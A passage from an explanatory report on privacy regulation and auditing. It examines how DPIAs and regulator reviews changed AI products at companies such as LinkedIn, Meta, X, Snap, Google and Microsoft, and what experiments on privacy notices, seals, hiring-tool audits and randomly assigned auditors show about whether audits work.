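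The change at Etsy was smaller still. Its chatbot answered common questions from help articles and other customer service material, and the company had configured it not to hold general conversations. The DPC began discussing the chatbot with Etsy in March 2025 and made recommendations in June, and Etsy launched it in September. Etsy added a sentence that lets customers find out how long it keeps their chats. This is a real improvement, but Etsy might have done the same after a single complaint.

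### Training on people's posts and messages

LinkedIn is a better example of a design change. In March 2025 it told the DPC that it would start training generative AI on EU members' data in November. After the review, it reduced the kinds of data it would use and shortened the period they came from. It also added filters to keep potentially sensitive material from certain pages and groups, including trade union content, out of the training data. Leaving data out protects people more reliably than a notice does, because a model can't memorise a post it was never trained on.

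LinkedIn had reasons to be careful besides the DPC's review. The company had suspended training on British users' data in September 2024, after the ICO raised concerns. A month later the DPC fined it €310 million over targeted advertising, and that December the EDPB published its opinion on AI models. LinkedIn may also have asked for more data than it needed because it expected to give some up. To judge this, an outsider would need to compare the original plan with the final one, and the DPC published neither.

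The Data Protection Commission says that it "has not approved or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of the data for training, even though the company accepted its recommendations. It also says that its concerns do not currently justify further intervention. It takes the same position on Meta. Both companies must report on how well their safeguards work, LinkedIn within five months of starting the training.

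Meta paused its AI training plans in June 2024 at the DPC's request and resumed them in 2025 with the changes in the table. The campaign group noyb had filed complaints in 11 European countries shortly before the pause, so the DPC does not deserve all the credit. Users gained almost a year in which Meta did not train on their posts, and more time to object. But Meta kept its plan to use adults' public posts unless they objected, which was the part noyb disliked most. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop the training.

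A missing DPIA can also delay a launch. In June 2023 Google postponed the EU release of its chatbot Bard after the DPC said it had not received a DPIA or a detailed briefing. Google released Bard there a month later, with more information and controls for users. Google probably wanted to release a rival to ChatGPT quickly, so the delay gave it a reason to answer the regulator's questions. Even so, the DPC opened a formal inquiry in September 2024 into whether Google had carried out any DPIA it needed before developing its PaLM 2 model.

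### When X did not follow its plan

The social media company X shared a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) while developing its chatbot Grok, according to *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. X started training Grok on Europeans' public posts in May 2024, but many users did not get the promised way to opt out until July.

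In August 2024 the DPC asked Ireland's High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used its power to do so. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in September it made that commitment permanent. The court case is a much more likely cause of this change than the review of the DPIA, since X had started training despite the review. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of Europeans' posts to train AI.

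X's case also shows why the DPC needs to check products after launch. If it closes the file after reading a DPIA, it can't know what users see months later.

### Private messages and AI agents

On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced a result that may be its most important so far. It concerned several companies that had planned to train AI on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools. For example, if someone connected an agent to her email account to arrange a meeting, the company could then train its next model on what the agent read there, including messages from friends who had never agreed to this and probably didn't know about the agent.

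The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) says that the companies have clearly committed not to do this, and that such training does not comply with the GDPR. This is a much firmer position than the regulator took on public posts. Several companies also promised not to train on specially protected data, such as health records, but talks on this continue.

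The commitments protect the friends, who had no setting to switch off and so could not have protected themselves. The companies dropped the plans during their talks with the DPC, which supports its account, though some may have decided that a public scandal would hurt them more than the data would help. The DPC did not name the companies, so journalists and customers cannot hold any of them to the commitments.

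The DPC says it will work to make sure the companies keep their commitments. It could check by planting fake emails in accounts connected to each agent, similar to how the retail chain could plant fake applications.

### A stronger control on Meta's developers

One of the most substantial changes described in the DPC's annual report concerns outside developers' access to Meta users' data, the kind of access that led to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In 2024 the DPC recommended that Meta reconsider how it verifies these developers' identities. Meta replied in February 2025 that it had extended its identity checks to all developers and added a compulsory questionnaire about how they handle data. Developers who don't complete their annual review lose access until they do.

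This control can stop data from leaving the company, so it goes further than a new notice. The evidence comes from Meta's own reply, in which it mentioned testing its enforcement process, but the DPC's summary doesn't give the results. An auditor could check the control by choosing 100 developers with overdue reviews and trying to retrieve data through their apps. Meta also had other reasons to improve, including the FTC's 2020 order.

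The same annual report praises Irish supermarkets and convenience stores for completing 215 DPIAs in three years. That number measures only completion.

### Britain: hiring tools and Snapchat's chatbot

The ICO audited suppliers of AI hiring tools, and they accepted nearly all its recommendations, though it confirmed only that they had made progress on carrying them out. The suppliers had a commercial reason to cooperate, because employers may avoid a tool if its supplier won't fix it. The ICO encouraged employers to check by publishing questions to ask before buying an AI hiring tool.

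Snap, the company behind Snapchat, gave its paying British users a chatbot called My AI, based on OpenAI's technology, in February 2023, and offered it to all British users in April. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap's DPIA had not adequately assessed the risks of generative AI, especially to users aged 13 to 17. The ICO warned that Snap might have to withdraw My AI in the UK until it had adequately assessed those risks.

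Snap had already written four versions of its privacy risk assessment. In November 2023 it submitted a fifth, which described the processing in more detail and examined more closely whether the processing was necessary and proportionate and what risks it posed to teenagers. The ICO accepted this version in May 2024 and closed the case without a penalty.

The investigation clearly led to a better risk assessment, but its effect on the chatbot, which stayed available throughout, is harder to determine. The ICO said that Snap had shown it "had implemented appropriate mitigations", but its announcement did not list any that Snap had added because of the investigation. In January 2024, between the ICO's warning and its final decision, Snap gave parents a way to stop My AI from replying to their children. The warning may have contributed to this change. But Snap had promised other parental features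 for My AI in April 2023, before the investigation began, and newspapers had reported that the chatbot gave unsuitable advice to testers posing as teenagers.

A researcher who counted accepted DPIAs would class Snap as a success, but she would need Snap's internal plans from before October 2023 to count any product changes the review caused.

### How the Dutch government negotiated with Microsoft

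As a customer, the Dutch government can stop buying from Microsoft, but it cannot fine the company. In 2018 it used Microsoft Office on about 300,000 computers. The Ministry of Justice and Security, which negotiates with Microsoft for all of central government, hired the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of the software.

The consultants used Office as an employee would, recorded what the programs sent to Microsoft, and compared this with Microsoft's documentation. They learned that Microsoft could collect 23,000 to 25,000 types of event from Office, and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. The data sometimes included the subject line of an email or a sentence that someone had checked with the spelling tool. The government had no full list of what Microsoft collected and no setting to switch the collection off.

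The DPIA, published in November 2018, identified eight high risks. Microsoft then gave customers more control over the data, documented what it collected, and agreed to a contract that limited what it could use the data for. The consultants retested the software and reported in July 2019 that the new desktop version no longer had these high risks if administrators chose the right settings, but that the web version and some mobile apps still did. In November 2019, Microsoft announced similar contract terms for all its business customers worldwide.

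The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, also started investigating their contracts with Microsoft in April 2019 and expressed serious concerns that October. Its investigation may have helped persuade Microsoft to offer the terms to everyone, but it can hardly explain the first Dutch results, because Microsoft had begun negotiating with the ministry before it started.

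This case provides better evidence of a design change than the Irish ones. The consultants measured what the software did before and after the negotiations, and the ministry published the reports, so other experts could look for mistakes. The consultants worked for one side of the negotiation and had an interest in showing that their method produced results, but anyone with the software and suitable equipment could record the same traffic.

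### Google's deadline in Dutch schools

A similar DPIA of Google's office software found ten high risks. Eight remained after the first talks with Google, and the government asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice. SURF, which buys technology for Dutch universities and colleges, and SIVON, which does so for schools, faced similar problems with the education version.

In spring 2021 the authority advised schools to stop using Google's software before the new school year unless Google fixed the problems. Google had a few months to fix them or risk losing Dutch classrooms. If it didn't, schools that followed the advice would have had to move their lessons and files over the summer.

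Google reached an agreement with SURF and SIVON that July, accepting stricter limits on its use of pupils' data and a timetable for technical changes. Some of the changes took much longer than the summer, and a version of the Chromebook operating system in which Google acts only as the schools' processor did not arrive until August 2023. Schools also had to change settings themselves, for example to block Google services that the agreement did not cover.

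In Denmark, Helsingør had found it hard to negotiate with Google alone while its pupils waited for their laptops. The Dutch schools negotiated together, and their regulator set a deadline. It is hard to say whether the joint negotiation or the deadline mattered more, since Google faced both at the same time.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

SURF used the same approach for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and files, summarise them and write new text. In December 2024 SURF published a DPIA listing four high risks and advised universities and colleges not to use Copilot for the time being. It was unclear what data Microsoft collected about Copilot's users, and people who asked for their data did not get a complete, understandable answer. Copilot could also produce false statements about real people, which a busy reader might accept because they appeared next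 to genuine documents.

In September 2025, after talks with Microsoft, SURF reported that no high risks were left, but it still rated two risks as medium. Copilot could give inaccurate information about people, and Microsoft kept data about how people used Copilot for up to 18 months. SURF advised institutions to be careful, for example by setting rules on what staff may use Copilot for, and planned to reassess both risks after six months.

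If Microsoft explains more fully what it collects, a university can judge the risk better and may lower its rating, even though the software still collects the same data. The remaining risk of false statements also differs from the problems with Office in 2018. Microsoft could shorten an 18-month retention period with a decision and some engineering, but it can't eliminate a language model's errors that way, so the institutions have to decide whether to accept them.

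Smaller customers can benefit from these reviews without paying for them. The retail chain could not make Microsoft rewrite a contract, but it can read SURF's DPIA and copy the recommended settings. To have its hiring tool tested, it would need to share the cost with other employers that use the same supplier. The supplier would also find a joint request from fifty customers much harder to refuse.

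### Why these cases are not typical

In all the strongest cases, someone with power over the company read the findings. Microsoft could have lost a government contract, and LinkedIn could have been ordered to stop its AI training. The British employer that used an interview chatbot despite its own "very high" risk rating faced no such pressure.

Timing also helped. LinkedIn could leave posts out of a model it had not yet trained, and Google had a fixed deadline, the start of the school year. But a review can also lead to changes after release, as when Microsoft changed software that was already on hundreds of thousands of computers. And an early review is not always enough, since X showed the regulator its DPIA during development and still launched without giving every user the opt-out.

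The table also includes only cases that somebody wanted to publicise. Its five AI products are less than 3% of the 180 that the DPC reviewed, and only two of the five involved a reported change in how data was handled. The DPC chose which cases to describe in reports on its own work, and it had little reason to write about recommendations that led to no change, unless the dispute reached a court.

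The companies are also partly self-selected. In 2025 the DPC had 352 supervisory contacts directly related to technology companies, and the companies started 152 of them. A company that approaches its regulator months before a launch is probably more willing than average to change its plans. The Dutch buyers focused on products that hundreds of thousands of people use, where the vendor has the most to lose. A little-known supplier of hiring software might ignore a customer's DPIA.

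Some of the changes would have happened anyway, because companies often rewrite their notices and help pages between announcing a product and releasing it. To estimate how much the DPC adds, a researcher could list all its recommendations for each of the 180 products, then check which ones the company carried out and which were already in its first plan. The DPC probably has most of these documents.

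Even that would measure only changes to products. To find out whether people were better protected, the DPC could ask LinkedIn how many members opted out after seeing the new notice, or test how many trade union posts got past the filter.

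## What comparisons and experiments show about the effect of audits

LinkedIn trained its AI on less data after the Irish regulator's review, but it might have done so anyway. To find out what a review causes, researchers have to compare reviewed organisations with similar ones that were not reviewed. They also have to measure the results themselves, because auditors who report an improvement are judging their own work. And they have to wait long enough to see whether any improvement lasts.

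### What a convincing test would need

Suppose a regulator wants to audit 200 suppliers of AI hiring tools but has staff for only 100 audits. It could choose the 100 at random. A year later, researchers who don't know which ones it chose could send all 200 suppliers a fake application, ask for its deletion, and then request a copy of any data the supplier still holds.

Assigning audits by lottery matters because audited companies usually differ from others even before the audit. Suppliers that volunteer may be unusually careful, so simply comparing them with unaudited suppliers would make audits look more effective than they are. Suppliers that a regulator picks because of complaints may be unusually careless, and the same comparison would make audits look less effective than they are.

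The test would also have to be large. If 60 of the 100 audited suppliers deleted the application and 50 of the 100 others did, the difference would be 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about −4 to +24, so the audits might have had no effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size, the researchers would need almost 400 suppliers in each group, far more than the number of organisations the ICO audits in a year.

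No comparison or experiment appears to have tested whether DPIAs or privacy audits of AI change outcomes. Wairimu and colleagues cite earlier research that includes comparisons of assessment methods and a "report card" for finished reports, but these concern the quality of documents. The nearest evidence on outcomes comes from studies of websites, phone apps, face analysis, hiring and factories.

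### Letters to German website owners

The best experiment on a privacy fault tested the effect of simply pointing it out. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, scanned about 1.3 million German websites for one mistake. Sites that track visitors with Google Analytics were supposed to turn on a setting that makes Google shorten each visitor's IP address before storing it. On 12.7% of the sites, the owner had not done so.

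The researchers randomly divided 4,594 owners of such sites into a control group, which received no message, and 18 groups that received a letter or an email. The message came from a private citizen, a group of computer scientists or a group of legal scholars. It described the mistake as harmful to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could lead to a fine. Software then checked every site four times a day.

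Within about two months, 56.6% of the contacted owners had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. The most effective combination was a letter from the legal scholars that cited the law, after which 76.3% of owners fixed the problem, compared with 33.9% after an email from the computer scientists about privacy. The wording alone made a clear difference. After the first message, about 30% of owners who read about privacy had acted, compared with 43% of those who read about the GDPR and 50% of those who also read about fines, which the senders had no power to impose.

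A reminder also helped. The share of owners who had fixed the problem rose from 41.2% before it to 56.6% afterward. Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5% of the corrected sites had gone back to the old setting.

In a survey afterwards, 19.5% of respondents said they hadn't known their site used Google Analytics. Of the owners who complied, 36% did so by removing it. These owners had been collecting data they didn't need, which the necessity test in a DPIA is supposed to catch.

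The experiment probably overstates what an audit can do. Maass and colleagues deliberately chose a mistake that software can detect with certainty, that is easy to correct, and that nobody has a reason to keep. They also acknowledge that the setting does little for visitors' privacy in practice. A polite letter from an auditor is much less likely to persuade a supplier to stop training its model on job applications, because the supplier would be giving up something valuable.

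### Websites with privacy seals

A company can also have its practices certified and show customers a seal. The best-known privacy seal of the 2000s came from TRUSTe, which charged websites for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without seals, using test results from the company SiteAdvisor. Its software signed up to each site with a new email address to measure the junk mail that followed, and installed the site's downloads on a test computer to look for spyware.

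| | Sites | Share that SiteAdvisor's tests found untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites certified by TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as other sites. They still did worse when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, or looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms. He attributes this to adverse selection, in which the sites with the most to hide gain the most from buying a seal that is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a site to change anything. BBBOnLine, a rival, examined applicants more closely. Its sites did better than average, but only three of the 287 were untrustworthy, a number so small that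 the difference could be due to chance.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of an early version of Edelman's study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both could be right, because a site could have improved to get the seal and still have been worse than average. Edelman compared sites that had sought a seal with sites that mostly had not, so his figures show that the seal was a poor guide for users, but not that certification made any site worse. To measure the effect of certification, he would have needed to test the same sites before and after they applied.

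SiteAdvisor's tests also covered spyware and junk mail, which TRUSTe's privacy seal did not restrict in the same way. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But a 2014 FTC case supported his doubts about TRUSTe's diligence. The FTC alleged that between 2006 and 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it promised, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle.

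A later study, *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (2018), measured something closer to privacy. Irwin Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 free Android apps for children on specially modified phones and recorded what data the apps sent and to whom. Most of the apps potentially broke the US law on children's data. That law lets industry groups certify that a company follows the rules, under "safe harbour" schemes that the FTC approves. Certified apps were not clearly better than the rest. The recordings are direct evidence of what the apps did, whatever their policies said. But only a small share of the apps were certified, and their developers had chosen to apply, so this comparison has the same weakness as Edelman's.

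### Naming companies whose software fails

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Without the companies' help, they ran 1,270 photographs of members of parliament through each product and found that each made by far the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

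| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies improved a great deal, and Amazon and Kairos both had higher error rates in 2018 than any of them. This suggests that bad publicity can change an AI product within about a year, even without a law or a fine. But nobody tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, which is why the table has empty cells, and they may have been improving at the same pace from a worse starting point. The sample is also only five companies, and a company that knows the test can improve its results on similar photographs without doing as well on other images, such as blurred ones from a security camera.

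Reducing errors is also a different goal from protecting privacy. Software that recognises more faces correctly can be used to track more people. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guesses people's sex, and that decision did more for privacy than any improvement in the feature's accuracy.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination,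 but the city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a much lower ratio and keep using the tool.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to job applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes how 155 students searched for these documents from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

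The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including conclusions reached by people. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. A missing audit may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, believes its tool is exempt or is ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. The retail chain could also say that the law does not apply to it, for much the same reason as in California.

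The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 from its website before the students began. An employer has good reason to withhold a bad result, because a rejected applicant could use the report in a discrimination lawsuit, which may cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day.

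*Null Compliance* reports only one change in practice. An employer told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. Nobody knows whether this helped applicants, because the law does not require bias audits of human recruiters.

The city did little to check the audits that did appear. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the state comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's consumer and worker protection agency had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it.

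The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has since added staff and a research and analytics division, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. No penalty under the hiring law appears to be public yet.

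### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The employers in New York chose their auditors, as Facebook did when it picked PwC. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies lose that choice. Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to put a random half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

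- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

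Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules reduced false reports by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and these firms reported more truthfully when working under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system had just attracted more honest auditors.

The researchers then measured pollution themselves, about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new rules emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, this would move an average plant from the 50th percentile of emissions to about the 42nd. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

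Auditors in Gujarat already needed a certificate, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. China's rules on compulsory privacy audits contain a similar limit on repeat audits, but the experience in Gujarat suggests that such a limit achieves little by itself.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the group got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce each other. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if the measurements weren't repeated, and lenient auditors would still get more work without random assignment. Gray's proposal that the FTC hire and direct Facebook's assessors would adopt only some of these changes, so it might have a much smaller effect.

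### Would the same rules work for privacy audits?

The private firms that write SOC 2 reports have the same conflict of interest. A low price could be a warning sign here too, as in Gujarat, where audits sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements. A privacy report that costs less than a few days of an auditor's time probably involved little testing.

A second auditor could also repeat some privacy checks, for example by tracing five of the 25 deletion requests that the first auditor sampled, or by running the same membership inference test on the same version of a model. If the results differed, the regulator would have a reason to review the first auditor's other reports.

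But much of privacy law can't be checked with a measurement like a pollution reading. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether a hiring tool is proportionate. Paying auditors more when a second auditor agrees with them would give them a reason to concentrate on points that nobody disputes, such as whether a DPIA has a date. The evidence can also change quickly between visits. If a supplier deletes an old database after the first audit, the second auditor might wrongly conclude that the first made a mistake.

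The more serious difference is that Gujarat's regulator received every audit, could close a plant or have its electricity cut off, and punished violations fairly often when it had evidence. If a privacy report became more truthful but no regulator saw it, a supplier might have little reason to change anything. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

### What the successful cases had in common

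| Study | Publicity | Possible sanction | Who did the checking | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German websites | None | Some messages mentioned fines, but the senders could not impose them | University researchers | Reminder and frequent scans | Many more corrections than in the control group |
| TRUSTe's seal | The seal itself | Loss of the seal, which was very rare | A certifier paid by the site | Mainly users' complaints | Certified sites were worse than others |
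| Children's apps | The certificate | Loss of the certificate | An industry scheme the developer joined | Depended on the scheme | No clear advantage |
| Face analysis | Researchers published each company's error rates | None | Outside researchers | A second test | Large improvements at the named companies |
| New York hiring tools | Employers published their own results | Fines, none known | An auditor hired by the employer | Yearly audits, poorly checked | Few reports, mostly favourable |
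| Gujarat | None | Fines, closure or loss of electricity | A randomly assigned auditor paid from a central fund | Random repeat measurements | More truthful reports and less pollution |

In the three successful cases, the company did not choose who checked it, and someone measured the result again later. In the three disappointing ones, the company or developer chose the certifier or auditor. This pattern fits the explanation that companies choose lenient certifiers and auditors, but six studies from such different fields can't prove it. Only the German and Indian studies used random assignment, and neither varied publicity or the size of an actual penalty. The fault in the German study was also unusually easy to correct.

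The effect of publicizing an audit seems to depend on who controls the publication. Microsoft could not remove *Gender Shades* from the internet, but an employer in New York can take down its own audit. The Gujarat experiment worked without any publicity, probably because the regulator already had the power to act on what it learned.

### Can a weak audit be worse than none?

Some critics argue that bad audits do harm because people trust them. A user who sees a privacy seal may hand over data she would otherwise have withheld. Edelman cites research on price comparison sites in which merchants with a seal could charge more without losing customers. Seals can also influence lawmakers. In 1999 the FTC endorsed private certification, including TRUSTe's, as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. If the seals were unreliable, they may have helped delay a law that would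 have protected people better.

Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should increase someone's trust only if trustworthy organisations are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By his figures, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. A user who knew this would have trusted a site less after seeing the seal. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, though few users are likely to have read those terms.

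The argument assumes that someone believes the audit and would have been more careful without it. In Gujarat, the regulator thought the old audits were useless and mostly filed them, so the false reports wasted money but probably did not fool the regulator. In New York, even trained students struggled to find the reports, and applicants who never see a report can't be reassured by it. None of these studies measured whether a favourable audit led people to give away more data or regulators to make fewer inspections. FTC staff still asked questions despite PwC's clean reports on Facebook.

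Abolishing weak audits would also leave people with only the company's own claims. The comptroller found 17 potential problems in New York only because employers had published documents to check. The objection is much stronger against a seal than against a detailed report, because readers who see in a report that the auditor checked 25 cases can discount it, but they can't tell from a logo how much work the auditor did.

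Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad site, and publishing the complaints they receive. Liability would give certifiers a reason to turn some customers away. It would also make certificates more expensive, and companies may not want to pay for a strict one. BBBOnLine, for example, closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had signed up.
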